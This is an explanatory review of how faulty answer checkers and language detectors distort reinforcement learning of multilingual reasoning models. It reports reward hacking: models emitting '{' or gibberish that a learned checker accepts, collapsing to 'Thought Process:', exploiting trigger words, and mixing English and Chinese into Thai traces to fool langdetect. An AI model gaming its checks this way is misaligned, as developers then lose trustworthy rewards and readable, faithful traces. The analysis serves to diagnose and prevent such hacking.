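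For a student learning how to solve a problem, the working may matter more than the answer, so a correct number with an explanation in a foreign language is little help. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* lists education, auditing, and adapting a product to local needs among the things that suffer when a model stops using the user's language.

The best language also depends on who reads the trace. A company's own reviewers may find English easier to check than Swahili. If a product hides the trace, users gain nothing from having it in their language but still get less accurate answers. In that case, a developer could let the model reason in any language and require only a clear explanation in the user's language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also suggests this compromise. The mathematics reward in *Jais 3* already works partly this way, since it ignores the language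 of the trace.

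## What happens when the format or answer check is wrong?

The programs that compute the rewards and accuracy figures in these comparisons make mistakes. A check can fail a response that it should pass (a false rejection) or pass one that it should fail (a false acceptance). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of such errors, concluded that the damage depends less on how often errors happen than on whether the model can learn to cause them.

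### How errors weaken the reward

Let a be the share of good responses that a check wrongly rejects, b the share of bad responses that it wrongly accepts, and p the true share of good responses. The average reward is then:

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

If the check rejects a fraction a of good responses and accepts a fraction b of bad ones, good responses earn 1 − a on average and bad ones earn b. The gap between them is therefore 1 − a − b instead of 1. For example, if the check rejects 10% of good responses and accepts 2% of bad ones, the gap is 0.88. Training still moves the model in the right direction, but the updates are 12% smaller before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

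*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that GRPO training moves a model towards correct solutions if this gap is positive and towards wrong answers if it is negative. If the gap is zero, the model drifts. This result assumes that errors are random and don't depend on what a response contains.

When a response must pass every check to earn any reward, false rejections add up. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of good responses, independently of one another, a good response passes all three with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so about 14% of good responses lose the whole reward. With an equally weighted sum, each error would remove only a third of the reward, and good responses would lose 5% of it on average. In the earlier example, where 2.7% of responses passed all three checks, these errors would lower the pass rate to 2.3% and the share of useful groups from about 20% to 17%.

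A response with several faults is less likely to be accepted by mistake. If each check independently accepts 2% of the responses it should reject, a response that should fail two checks passes both only 0.04% of the time. But a well-formatted Korean response with a wrong number should fail only the answer check, so the format and language checks won't catch the error.

The two kinds of error also have unequal effects under GRPO. Suppose four of eight responses are correct and the check rejects one of them. That response gets an advantage of −0.77, but the other three get +1.29, so training still favours correct solutions. If all eight are wrong and the check accepts one, the accepted response gets +2.65 and no correct response is rewarded. False acceptances can therefore do the most harm on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite code experiments from *Rate or Fate?* in which two runs had the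 same gap of 0.3. The run with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6 and the run with mostly false rejections scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 for a run with accurate rewards.

Some models tolerate a surprising number of random reward errors. Lv and colleagues, whose study is also in Gupta and Joshi's review, reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. That left a gap of 0.4 between the reward rates for correct and wrong answers, which should only have slowed its learning. Qwen results on MATH-500 also need caution, because a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points from completely random rewards. It could also reconstruct more than half of the test's problems from 60% of their text, which suggests that it had seen them before.

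### Why the average error rate misleads

Real checks err in systematic ways. They reject certain ways of writing a correct answer and accept certain mistakes, so training pushes the model to avoid those ways of writing and to make those mistakes.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested the effect of a faulty checker by adding errors to an accurate one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With accurate rewards, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

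| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers containing a common LaTeX marker, \\[ | Delay, until the model stopped using the marker |
| Rejects every correct answer in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close enough to the right one | Accuracy levelled off too low |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off too low |
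| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to produce text that the language detector misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic, even though the checker had at first rejected nearly every correct answer.

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% with the trigger word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with accurate rewards. The two words differed so much because of what the model wrote along with them. It put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly, but with "python" it wrote a program and made up the output.

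Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that an accurate checker would have given to all responses containing a trigger. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. Rewarding such a trigger tends to make accuracy level off, because the model soon earns full reward whether or not it solves the problem. Rewarding a common trigger with a negative value makes accuracy collapse. A rare trigger with a negative value usually disappears before it does any harm.

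The error rate at the start of training doesn't predict which of these will happen. The researchers showed this by changing the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the right answer. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

These results suggest that the main effect of an overly strict format rule in an all-or-nothing reward is to slow training, provided the model sometimes satisfies the rule. Models can learn such rules well. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek model with verifiable rewards, the share of answers missing the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards produced no such change. But if a check rejects every response to some type of question, the model learns nothing from those questions.

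### Correct answers that fail

Programs that compare answers by fixed rules often reject correct answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o to decide which were correct. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult dataset. A rule can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°. The programs rejected correct answers from stronger models more often, because those models solved harder problems whose answers are more complicated to compare.

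Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *TinyV*. Of 226,000 responses that a rule-based program had rejected, two language models judged 38.5% to be correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct ones, though the paper's summary is unclear about this. A manual review of 200 of these cases found one mistake by the language models. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer being checked or the stored answer, followed by formatting and notation.

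Answers that contain words create a problem when the reward also checks language. Suppose a question is translated into Korean but its stored answer is still "Monday". If the model boxes the Korean word for Monday, it fails the answer check. If it boxes the English word, it may fail the language check. In that case no response can pass both checks, and the model learns nothing from the question. A sum of separate rewards would still give credit for passing one of the two.

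In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) found that adding a full stop or a line break was sometimes enough to make a checker reject a correct answer. Xin rewrote 4,990 answers without changing their value, and four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of the four were settings of Math-Verify, the library that Fan and colleagues use for testing, and they gave different results on 49.9% of the rewritten answers.

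With Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. But half of the rewritten answers in that test differed only in whitespace or punctuation, and real models don't produce such variants at that rate. Xin's results can help find rules to fix, but they don't measure how many correct answers the checker would reject in a training run.

Number formats differ between languages too. Greek, like many European languages, uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred and 3,5 means three and a half. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scoring program deleted commas and read what remained as an English number, so it turned 17.500 into 17.5 and 3,5 into 35. Six of their model's answers used the Greek thousands separator, and the program marked five of them wrong although they were right.

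The five errors affected only 0.45% of the 1,100 mathematics questions. But if used as a reward, the program would have consistently penalised Greek number formatting, and the model could have learned to write 17500 instead. The program could also have accepted 3,5 when the right answer was 35. The researchers found the fault only when they reviewed the program for use in reinforcement learning, because tests in English could not have revealed it. A developer can fix it by converting each number according to the conventions of the required language before comparing it.

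A checker can extract the wrong answer from a response even when it compares answers correctly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's program for multiple-choice questions originally treated the last option mentioned in a response as the model's answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why option D was wrong, the program recorded D. This penalised longer explanations and gave one of their models a false lead of 29.8 points. Changing the program to read the requested answer line first fixed the problem.

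False rejections also leave some groups with no apparent successes. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the rule-based program rejected every response to 50% of questions, while language models rejected every response to only 35%. The model therefore got no signal from 15% of the questions, although it had solved each of them at least once. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting these errors raised average accuracy at the end of training from 51.8% to 54.5%.

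That loss seems to conflict with Egashira and colleagues' experiment, where false rejections only delayed learning. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can always write a decimal number in another format, but some mathematical answers may have no form that a given checker accepts, or none that the model is likely to find.

### Wrong answers that pass

Guessing is the simplest way to earn reward without solving a problem, which is why Mistral rewrote its multiple-choice questions. With four options, at least one of eight random guesses is right 90% of the time, and training will favour guessing whenever careful reasoning succeeds less than 25% of the time. Requiring Korean text and a boxed answer doesn't prevent this, because a guess can meet both requirements.

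When one answer is more common than the others, a model can score higher by always giving that answer than by guessing at random. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's original set of Greek logic questions had three possible answers, in the proportions 891, 270 and 165, so a model that always gave the most common one would score 67%. They therefore calculated accuracy separately for each answer and averaged the three results, which gives that strategy only 33%. In training, a developer can balance the answers or use questions with many possible answers.

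A checker that allows for rounding can also accept a wrong answer. One of the four checkers that Xin tested accepts numbers within 0.01% of the stored answer. This is sensible for decimals, but it also lets 10,001 pass when the correct answer is 10,000. In Xin's tests, the checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. A tolerance this small gives the model little to exploit. Egashira and colleagues accepted errors of at least 10%, and by about step 50 nearly every response earned the reward.

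A model can also pass by giving several answers at once if the program looks for the stored number anywhere in the box. For example, a response of "6, 8 or 9" could pass on the divisor question. Checking only the last box doesn't prevent this, since all three numbers can be in the same box. The program has to reject boxes with more than one answer unless the question asks for several.

Faulty reasoning can also produce correct answers. To count the divisors of 196, the model should multiply 3 by 3. If it adds them instead, it gets 6, which is wrong. But the same mistake gives the right answer for 15, which has 2 × 2 = 4 divisors, because 2 + 2 is also 4. Training would reinforce the mistake on 15 and discourage it on 196, so varying the questions helps.

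Incomplete tests cause the same problem in programming, though not every false acceptance harms the model. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment with MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises whose tests miss some bugs, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but didn't affect accuracy on new problems. The number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently never learned to write the kind of bug that the tests missed.

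### Using a language model to check answers

A language model can recognise that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes" without a rule for it. For one dataset in Zhang and colleagues' survey, replacing a rule-based filter with GPT-4o-mini raised the share of mathematics solutions kept from 25% to 73%. The survey doesn't report how many of the additional solutions were correct.

Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model can make the reward less accurate. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers was therefore 0.90 with the rules and 0.50 with the model.

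A more cautious design runs the rules first and uses the language model to check only the answers they reject. An answer therefore passes if either check accepts it. With the error rates above, and assuming independent errors, this design would reject only 1.7% of correct answers but accept 33.6% of wrong ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers would be 0.65, which is worse than using the rules alone.

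Huang and colleagues had better results with this design, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second checker. On their training dataset, it recovered about half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, but about 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Because the rules had already settled most cases, more than 98% of all the answers the combined system accepted were still correct. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the combined system took 25.7% longer and raised average accuracy on six tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' smaller addition gained a similar 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding 6% to the time per step.

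Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned their checker, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while accuracy as judged by GPT-4o fell. The model being trained had started to produce answers such as a single "{" or a long passage of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The model's best average accuracy was 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone.

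The original checker had similar weaknesses. It accepted empty symbols as correct 23.6% of the time, but the model never exploited these weaknesses during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to find them. If so, a checker that worked for one model could fail with a stronger one.

Other models have learned even simpler exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of responses became only "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept phrases that introduce reasoning. In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Retraining the judge on the text it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search found other text that it wrongly accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

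The type of checker matters more than its size. Huang and colleagues found that checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were much easier to fool than xVerify, which gives a verdict directly. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in the main categories of attack. When they used it for training, its rewards stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's judgements throughout. The training result comes from only one run, but these findings make a checker that gives its verdict directly the better choice for a second checker.

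An all-or-nothing reward can limit the compute and risk involved in using a model-based checker. If a response passes the format and language checks but the rules reject its answer, the program can send the model only the contents of the box. In the earlier example, with pass rates of 90% for format, 10% for language and 30% for the answer, only about 6% of responses would reach the model. A response consisting of "Thought Process:" would be rejected before then, but a Korean trace with "{" in the box might still reach the model.

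Developers can also avoid difficult comparisons by training only on questions with simple answers, as DeepSeek and Mistral largely do. But Xu and colleagues found that models trained on easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check.

### Which exploits still earn a reward

Dobler and colleagues saw overfitting to a separate format reward in their early runs. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this because a well-formatted wrong answer receives no reward.

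*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a different kind of format failure after training Qwen3-8B with learned reward models and no separate format check. The prompts asked for a "####" marker before the answer to GSM8K problems and a box for harder ones. With three of the reward models, Qwen learned to use the box for everything and scored 0.00% on GSM8K. Its score on the harder problems rose from 19.8% to between 35.8% and 72.6%, so it could evidently still do arithmetic. A format check based on each prompt's instructions would have given the boxed GSM8K answers no reward during training.

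An all-or-nothing reward still reinforces any shortcut that leads to an accepted answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which models had to infer a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether their output labelled the examples correctly, so the models listed the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A format or language check would not have helped, because the answer check was measuring the wrong thing.

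A model can also earn an all-or-nothing reward without writing a useful trace, since a few words between the think tags can satisfy the format check. Wu and colleagues guarded against this in polyGRPO, which adds its format and accuracy rewards together, by requiring at least 100 characters of reasoning. They describe this as a precaution and don't report how often models took the shortcut. A model can easily meet a length rule with filler, and 100 characters hold much more content in Chinese than in English. Hard questions are a better safeguard, because a model will usually get them wrong if it skips the reasoning.

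| Behaviour | Reward that allowed it | Would an all-or-nothing reward pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format with a wrong answer | Separate format bonus, in Dobler and colleagues | No |
| A box where the prompt asked for another format | Learned reward models, in Feng and colleagues | No, if the check follows the prompt |
| Labels listed without finding the rule | Rule-based check of the labels, in Gupta and Joshi | Yes |
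| Approximate answer | Answer check with a wide tolerance, in Egashira and colleagues | Yes, with the same tolerance |
| "{" or gibberish as the answer | Rules plus a fine-tuned model, in Huang and colleagues | Yes, if format and language also pass |
| Correct answer after a few words of filler | Possible under an additive reward, in Wu and colleagues | Yes |

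## How can a model satisfy a language detector without writing in the language?

A model can pass a language check by writing just enough of the required language for the detector to recognise it and doing the rest of its reasoning in languages it handles better. In the clearest example, a model that Wang and colleagues trained with M-Thinker's reward wrote a response only partly in Thai, and langdetect gave it a 0.9999995 probability of being Thai.

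The Thai question was about a random positive odd number below 2010. The probability that the number's reciprocal has a finite decimal expansion is a/b in lowest terms, and the model had to find a + b. For an odd number n, 1/n has a finite decimal expansion only if n is a power of 5. Five of the 1,005 odd numbers below 2010 are powers of 5 (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625), so the probability is 5/1005, or 1/201, and the answer is 202.

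The model reached 202, but its reasoning is barely readable. It copied the whole question in Thai and then kept changing language, often several times in a line. It mostly used Thai for terms from the question, English for phrases such as "numbers less than 2010" and Chinese for many connecting words, including those for "therefore" and "must". It also used a few Korean words. An all-or-nothing reward that used langdetect would have given this response the full score.

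### What M-Thinker rewards

Zhang and colleagues, who developed M-Thinker, require the right format, answer and language, as Fan and colleagues do, but they add a score from a language model:

- If the format or language check fails, the reward is −1.
- If both pass but the answer is wrong, the reward is 0.
- If all three pass, the reward is 1 + c.

The score c, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the trace follows an English solution to the same problem. Without c, the reward would be almost the same as Fan and colleagues', except that it would score a format or language failure lower than a wrong answer.

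The training program calculates c as follows:

1. Before each round of training, the model writes eight solutions to the English version of the question, and the program picks a correct one at random.
2. A judge, DeepSeek-V3, lists the key results in the English solution, such as variable definitions, equations, important values and the final answer.
3. The judge looks for a mathematical equivalent of each result in the trace it is scoring.
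4. The score is the number of matches divided by the number of key results.

If the English solution has ten key results and a correct Thai response contains eight of them, c is 0.8 and the reward is 1.8.

Zhang and colleagues considered scoring how well the trace translates the English solution, but they expected that to produce literal, unnatural translations. Having the judge count matching results avoids this problem. However, the judge's instructions don't mention readability or mixed languages, so an equation introduced in Chinese counts as much as one introduced in Thai. Language experts scored 30 traces in each training language, and their scores agreed well with the judge's (average correlation 0.88). But the experts also counted matching results, so their agreement isn't evidence that the traces were in the right language.

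### What M-Thinker achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained on five languages and tested on ten. The table gives their average results on MMATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Right language | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for accuracy plus 0.1 for language | 18.6% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Accuracy and language added with equal weight | 48.4% | 46.7% | 23.0% |
| Format and language as gates, no judge | 95.8% | 35.8% | 34.4% |
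| Gates and judge, after one round | 91.8% | 39.9% | 36.9% |

Giving language the same weight as accuracy raised the joint score by about 13 points. Making language a gate added another 11, and the judge added about 2.5. In the second and third rows, a language failure lowers the reward by 1 point and a correct answer is worth 1 point, so the results differ because of how the reward combines the checks, not because of their weights. The gate lowered this model's accuracy by 11 points compared with the equal sum. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was about the same with the gate (58.8%) as with the 0.1 bonus (58.6%).

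The 7B model's joint score rose from 18.0% before training to 63.3% with the judge and a second round of training. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues compared the 7B model with DeepSeek-R1-0528, which answered more questions correctly (72.0% against 63.7%) but had a joint score of 46.9% because it used the required language only about half the time. Zhang and colleagues also tested 24 saved copies of each model to find the best one, which may slightly inflate their scores.

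All these language scores come from langdetect, the program that M-Thinker's reward had trained the models to satisfy. For the published version, Zhang and colleagues also asked people to look for mixed languages in 20 responses per language. These are the results for the five training languages:

| Language | 1.5B: passed langdetect | 1.5B: people found mixing | 7B: passed langdetect | 7B: people found mixing |
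|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 99.7% | 15% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Portuguese | 99.8% | 10% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Japanese | 99.8% | 30% | 97.9% | 0% |
| Korean | 98.2% | 45% | 99.4% | 5% |
| Thai | 99.9% | 55% | 95.7% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that langdetect is robust enough to guide training without significant reward hacking. This conclusion is fair for the 7B results outside Thai, but it is hard to accept for the smaller model, which mixed languages in 11 of 20 Thai responses while passing the detector almost every time. If its correct Thai responses were mixed as often as the rest, excluding the mixed ones would lower its joint score in Thai from 32.7% to about 15%.

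The reviewers recorded only whether a response mixed languages, so one English phrase may have counted as much as a trace mostly in Chinese. Their findings still help address a doubt about Wang and colleagues' example, which came from reproducing M-Thinker on different starting models. A poor reproduction could have made the method look worse than it was, but M-Thinker's own developers also found that mixed-language responses passed the check.

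### Why the detector returned Thai

A detector can assign a probability close to 1 to a language that makes up only part of a text. With langdetect, the other languages in the text can also help hide one another. It deletes Latin letters when non-Latin characters outnumber them two to one, and Chinese characters count towards that majority, so Chinese text can help hide English.

Suppose a response contains 500 Thai characters, 200 Chinese characters and 300 English letters. The Thai and Chinese together outnumber the English by more than two to one, so langdetect deletes the English. Thai was only half of the original text but makes up 71% of what remains, which is enough for langdetect to give Thai a probability close to 1. Without the Chinese, the Thai would not have outnumbered the English by two to one, so the English would have stayed in and made the response less likely to pass as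 Thai.

Wang and colleagues don't give character counts for their example, so this deletion may not have decided the result there, but the human review fits the explanation. Reviewers found that the 1.5B model mixed languages in an average of 43% of its Japanese, Korean and Thai responses, but only 12.5% of its French and Portuguese ones. langdetect can't delete English from a French response without deleting most of the French too. The model was also less accurate in Japanese, Korean and Thai, so it may have gained more by switching.

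A model can also easily add the required language by copying the question. The model in the example quoted the full Thai question at the start and repeated parts of it later, which gave langdetect plenty of fluent Thai that the model hadn't composed. A developer could remove passages that match the question before running the detector.

### Did the judge cause the mixing?

Wang and colleagues think the model used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to raise the judge's score, and added enough Thai to satisfy the detector. Their main evidence is a second model, trained from the same starting point with a 0.1 bonus for the language of the whole response and no judge. It learned to use the required language with little mixing of languages.

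The table shows the average share of lines in the required language on MMATH for both model sizes. "Before" is the model after supervised training, at the start of reinforcement learning.

| Language | 4B: before | 4B: 0.1 bonus | 4B: M-Thinker | 8B: before | 8B: 0.1 bonus | 8B: M-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 79.2% | 90.4% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Portuguese | 58.8% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 70.5% | 97.0% | 93.7% |
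| Japanese | 96.6% | 94.5% | 87.6% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| Korean | 90.2% | 89.7% | 92.0% | 92.5% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Thai | 89.6% | 96.9% | 81.8% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 92.1% |

When required to write in Thai, both models used less of it after M-Thinker's training than before, and more after training with the bonus. The language mixing therefore did not come only from supervised training. The share of Japanese also fell under M-Thinker, but the high initial shares are hard to interpret because the starting models repeated themselves so much in Japanese.

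Besides using different judges, the two runs penalized language failures differently. Failing the language check lowered the first model's reward by 0.1 points, whereas under M-Thinker it turned a reward of up to 2 into −1. With a penalty this strict, the model can benefit from reasoning in English only if the detector misses it. Wang and colleagues also took the training settings for the M-Thinker run from Zhang and colleagues, so other details may have differed.

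A rough calculation shows when a model earns more reward by mixing languages. On Thai problems, the 4B model answered 27.8% correctly with the bonus and 35.1% with M-Thinker. Suppose a model answers 28% correctly in pure Thai and 35% when it mixes languages. Under an all-or-nothing reward, mixing then earns more if the detector catches less than a fifth of the mixed responses, because 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28.

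M-Thinker's −1 penalty makes mixing riskier. If the judge gave correct responses 0.6 whether or not they mixed languages, mixing would raise the expected reward only if the detector caught fewer than about 7% of mixed responses. If the judge instead gave mixed responses 0.8 because they followed the English solution more closely, the limit would rise to about 11%, so the judge can increase the incentive to mix without rewarding mixing directly.

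With the 0.1 bonus, mixing languages would raise the expected reward even if the detector caught two-thirds of it, yet the model's Thai became purer in that run. This favours Wang and colleagues' explanation, unless M-Thinker's higher accuracy came from the judge's guidance and mixing didn't help.

Without the judge, Zhang and colleagues' 1.5B model used Arabic for 73.9% of Arabic questions, although it hadn't trained on Arabic. In four versions with the judge, the figure was between 33% and 49%. Comparing traces with English solutions may therefore have made the model use Arabic less. But each figure comes from a single run, and the judge made little difference in Spanish, Vietnamese or Chinese.

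Egashira and colleagues' OLMo model learned to fool a language detector without a judge, so a strict gate can cause this kind of hacking alone. M-Thinker's judge probably made the problem worse. To separate the judge's effect from that of the gates, a researcher would have to train the same model with M-Thinker's gates and no judge, then have people read the traces.

### How much of the text was in another language?

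Wang and colleagues' comparison of cut-offs shows how common the mixing was. The scores below are the percentages of MMATH responses that were correct and had at least the required share of lines in the target language. They must come from the 8B model, because the 4B M-Thinker model was only about 35% accurate in any language.

| Required share of lines | 0.1 bonus | M-Thinker | Progressive Code-Switching |
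|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| 90% | 30.2% | 34.0% | 37.1% |
| 95% | 27.2% | 22.9% | 34.3% |

Raising the requirement from 80% to 95% removes 40% of M-Thinker's passing responses, compared with 14% for the simple bonus and 9% for Progressive Code-Switching. Most of the responses M-Thinker loses fall between 90% and 95%. In a trace of 40 lines, those responses would have only three or four lines in another language, so the Thai example seems to be an extreme case for a model of this size.

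These figures probably understate the mixing, because Wang and colleagues label each line with langdetect, which can label a line as Thai even if a quarter of its letters are English.

### Labelling each line

Labeling each line separately prevents a model from passing with a response that is half English because the other half determines the overall label. It is also fast. In its developers' speed test, Lingua, another language detector, classified 225,000 texts in about 21 seconds in high-accuracy mode. At that rate, a program could label every line in a batch of 2,048 responses, at 50 lines each, in about ten seconds.

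The model can still exploit the way the program counts lines. If every line has equal weight, a trace with 18 one-word Thai lines and two long English paragraphs counts as 90% Thai. Wang and colleagues checked their own model for this by measuring the longest line of each MMATH response. These lines averaged 183 to 223 tokens, depending on the language, and were longer than the simple-bonus model's in every language except Thai.

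They then tested whether the long lines contained English. langdetect labelled at least 96.7% of them as the target language, but this is weak evidence because langdetect can miss English within a line. They got better evidence by using DeepSeek-V3 to check whether each longest line contained more than one language, ignoring mathematics. It found mixing in only 0.7% to 1.6% of them.

DeepSeek-V3's result makes large-scale undetected language mixing in the longest lines unlikely. The result would be more convincing if Wang and colleagues had also given DeepSeek-V3 lines from M-Thinker's responses, to confirm that it recognises mixing when it is there. They tested only one line per response, so they could have missed English phrases spread through shorter lines.

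There may be an innocent reason for the longer lines. A detector has more evidence in a long line, so a reward based on line labels could teach a model to combine short lines that the detector often mislabels. This would matter most in French and Portuguese, where the detector can't rely on the alphabet. Portuguese lines did grow the most compared with the simple bonus, by 38%, but Korean lines grew by 32% even though Korean is easy to recognise from a few characters.

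Weighting each line by its length would remove the benefit of adding one-word lines, but detecting English within a line would require checking smaller pieces of text.

### Counting letters

The share of letters in the target language's script falls in proportion to the amount of foreign text, so measuring it avoids a detector's overconfidence. The count has to include every script. Kirouane and Petrocheilos count only Greek and Latin letters. This worked for their models, whose untrained versions mixed Greek with English, but a Thai version that counted only Thai and Latin letters would ignore Chinese. In the example with 500 Thai characters, 200 Chinese and 300 English, it would give 62.5% Thai instead of 50%.

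Japanese needs a different rule because normal Japanese text contains Chinese characters. A program could require a certain share of kana, the letters that Chinese doesn't use, but the share in normal text varies with subject and style.

A trace of 10,000 letters that is 90% Greek can contain 1,000 Latin letters, or roughly 200 English words in one block. Kirouane and Petrocheilos labelled sentences by hand to look for such passages and found that the original Qwen model changed language 16.4 times per 100 sentences on Greek questions, while their fine-tuned versions never did. Hand labelling is too slow for a reward, but a program could calculate the Greek share of each stretch of a few hundred letters and use the lowest as the score.

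Because the program removes code and formulas before the count, a model could also write its reasoning in English inside a code block and leave only a short Greek introduction to be measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested this trick, among other attacks, on their reward before training. The reward also requires a minimum number of letters outside code and LaTeX before it gives credit for language.

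Requiring a minimum amount of text stops a model from earning the language reward with almost none, but the model can still write enough Greek to reach the minimum and put the rest in code. For mathematics questions that don't need code, a developer could reject code blocks.

A minimum is useful with line labels too. Wang and colleagues leave out lines that contain only mathematics, so a trace with one Thai line and 30 lines of formulas scores 100% Thai. A Thai reader can follow a clear derivation in symbols, so this isn't always cheating, but it becomes a problem if the model leaves out explanations the reader needs.

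### Using a language model as the detector

A language model used as a judge can recognise languages mixed within a line, and a developer can tell it which foreign words to allow, but it needs much more computing power than a detector. Zhang and colleagues trained M-Thinker on 64 graphics processors and used 16 more to run the judge. Wang and colleagues point out that waiting for an external judge also slows training and can leave hardware idle.

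The model being trained can also learn to exploit a language model used as a detector, as Huang and colleagues found with models that checked answers. But the detector's errors may differ from langdetect's, so requiring both to approve a response would make language mixing harder to hide. To save computing power, a developer could run the language model only on responses that have passed the other checks, or use it to audit a random sample without affecting the reward.

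Replacing langdetect with another conventional detector may help less. Zhang and colleagues name fastText and two others that they didn't test. fastText doesn't delete Latin letters, but it can also be overconfident about mixed text.

### When a detector rejects the right language

Stricter language checks also reject more good responses, especially short ones. According to Lingua's developers, detectors usually rely on three-character sequences, which work well for several sentences but not for short phrases or single words, which contain too few of them. The French word "donc" ("therefore") has only two, "don" and "onc". A line-by-line check classifies many such fragments, so even a trace entirely in French may not score 100%.

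Short texts are even harder to identify when languages are closely related. The langdetect documentation uses the example "Otec matka syn", which means "father mother son" in both Czech and Slovak. Langdetect gave Slovak a probability of 57%, Polish 29% and Czech 13%. A check that uses the most likely label would reject these words in a Czech response. M-Thinker's check would reject them in a Czech or Slovak response, because it fails any text for which langdetect lists more than one language.

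Serbian and Bosnian, like Malay, have no langdetect profile. A developer can accept the label of a closely related language, such as Croatian, but then the check can't tell the two languages apart.

Formulas can make a detector misidentify the language, but if the program removes them, an answer consisting only of \boxed{202} has no text left to classify. The developer must then decide whether empty text passes. Rejecting it would penalise a clear answer, but accepting it is safe only if the reasoning trace must pass a separate language check.

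Borrowed terms are a reason not to require that a response use only one language. Wang and colleagues also print their own model's response to the question about odd numbers. It is in Thai, but the model adds "terminating decimal" in brackets after the Thai term. The English might be useful to a Thai student, but a check that rejected any second language would give this response the same reward as the unreadable one.

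## Does a response that passes show how the model reasoned?

Even a perfect language detector could identify only the language of a trace. People who rely on a trace usually also want it to be readable, so that they can follow the reasoning; sound, meaning that its steps are valid; and faithful, meaning that the model reached its answer by those steps. A trace can have any one of these properties without the others.

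A Korean trace for the question about the divisors of 196 is readable and sound if it factors 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplies 3 by 3. But it isn't faithful if the model remembered the answer from its training text and wrote the working to fit. If the model instead adds 3 and 3 and writes that down, the trace is faithful but unsound. The mixed Thai trace was largely sound and may have been faithful, but few people could read it.

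The three checks test only part of readability. The format check detects the tags and the box, and the language check identifies the language, but neither distinguishes a clear explanation from fluent nonsense. A correct answer is some evidence of sound reasoning but doesn't prove it, because a model can make a mistake and still reach the right number. None of the checks compares the trace with what happened inside the model.

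Faithfulness matters to AI safety researchers as well as users. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls written reasoning a boon for these researchers, who can read it to check on a model. A trace is much less useful for checking a model if it leaves out the real reason for an answer.

### What language do the middle layers use?

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model calculates the next token from the last layer's hidden state. A model could therefore write in Thai while its earlier layers work in something closer to English. Fan et al. and Wang et al. looked for this, and their results seem to conflict.

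Fan and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which works like this:

1. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer instead of the last one.
2. It applies the calculation that normally turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. It reads off the highest-scoring token at each position, which gives a string of text for that layer.

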